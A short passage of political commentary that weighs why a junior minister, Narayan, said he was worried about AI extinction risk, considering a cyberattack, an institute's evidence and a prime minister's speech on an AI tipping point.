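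The attack is the weakest of these explanations. It could have made Narayan more worried about hackers, but an interruption to pensions and benefits would be an odd reason to worry about the end of humanity. The institute's evidence is a better explanation because it concerned AI advancing beyond human control. Burnham's speech explains the timing better still. Once a prime minister has told MPs that AI is nearing a dangerous tipping point, a junior minister can admit to being worried without much risk, and would find it awkward to keep complaining about doomerism.

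Narayan may not have changed his mind. In October the news was that people in Westminster were too gloomy, and in December that the minister was worried. A minister who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent throughout could consistently have believed that colleagues exaggerated the danger and also have been worried about it.
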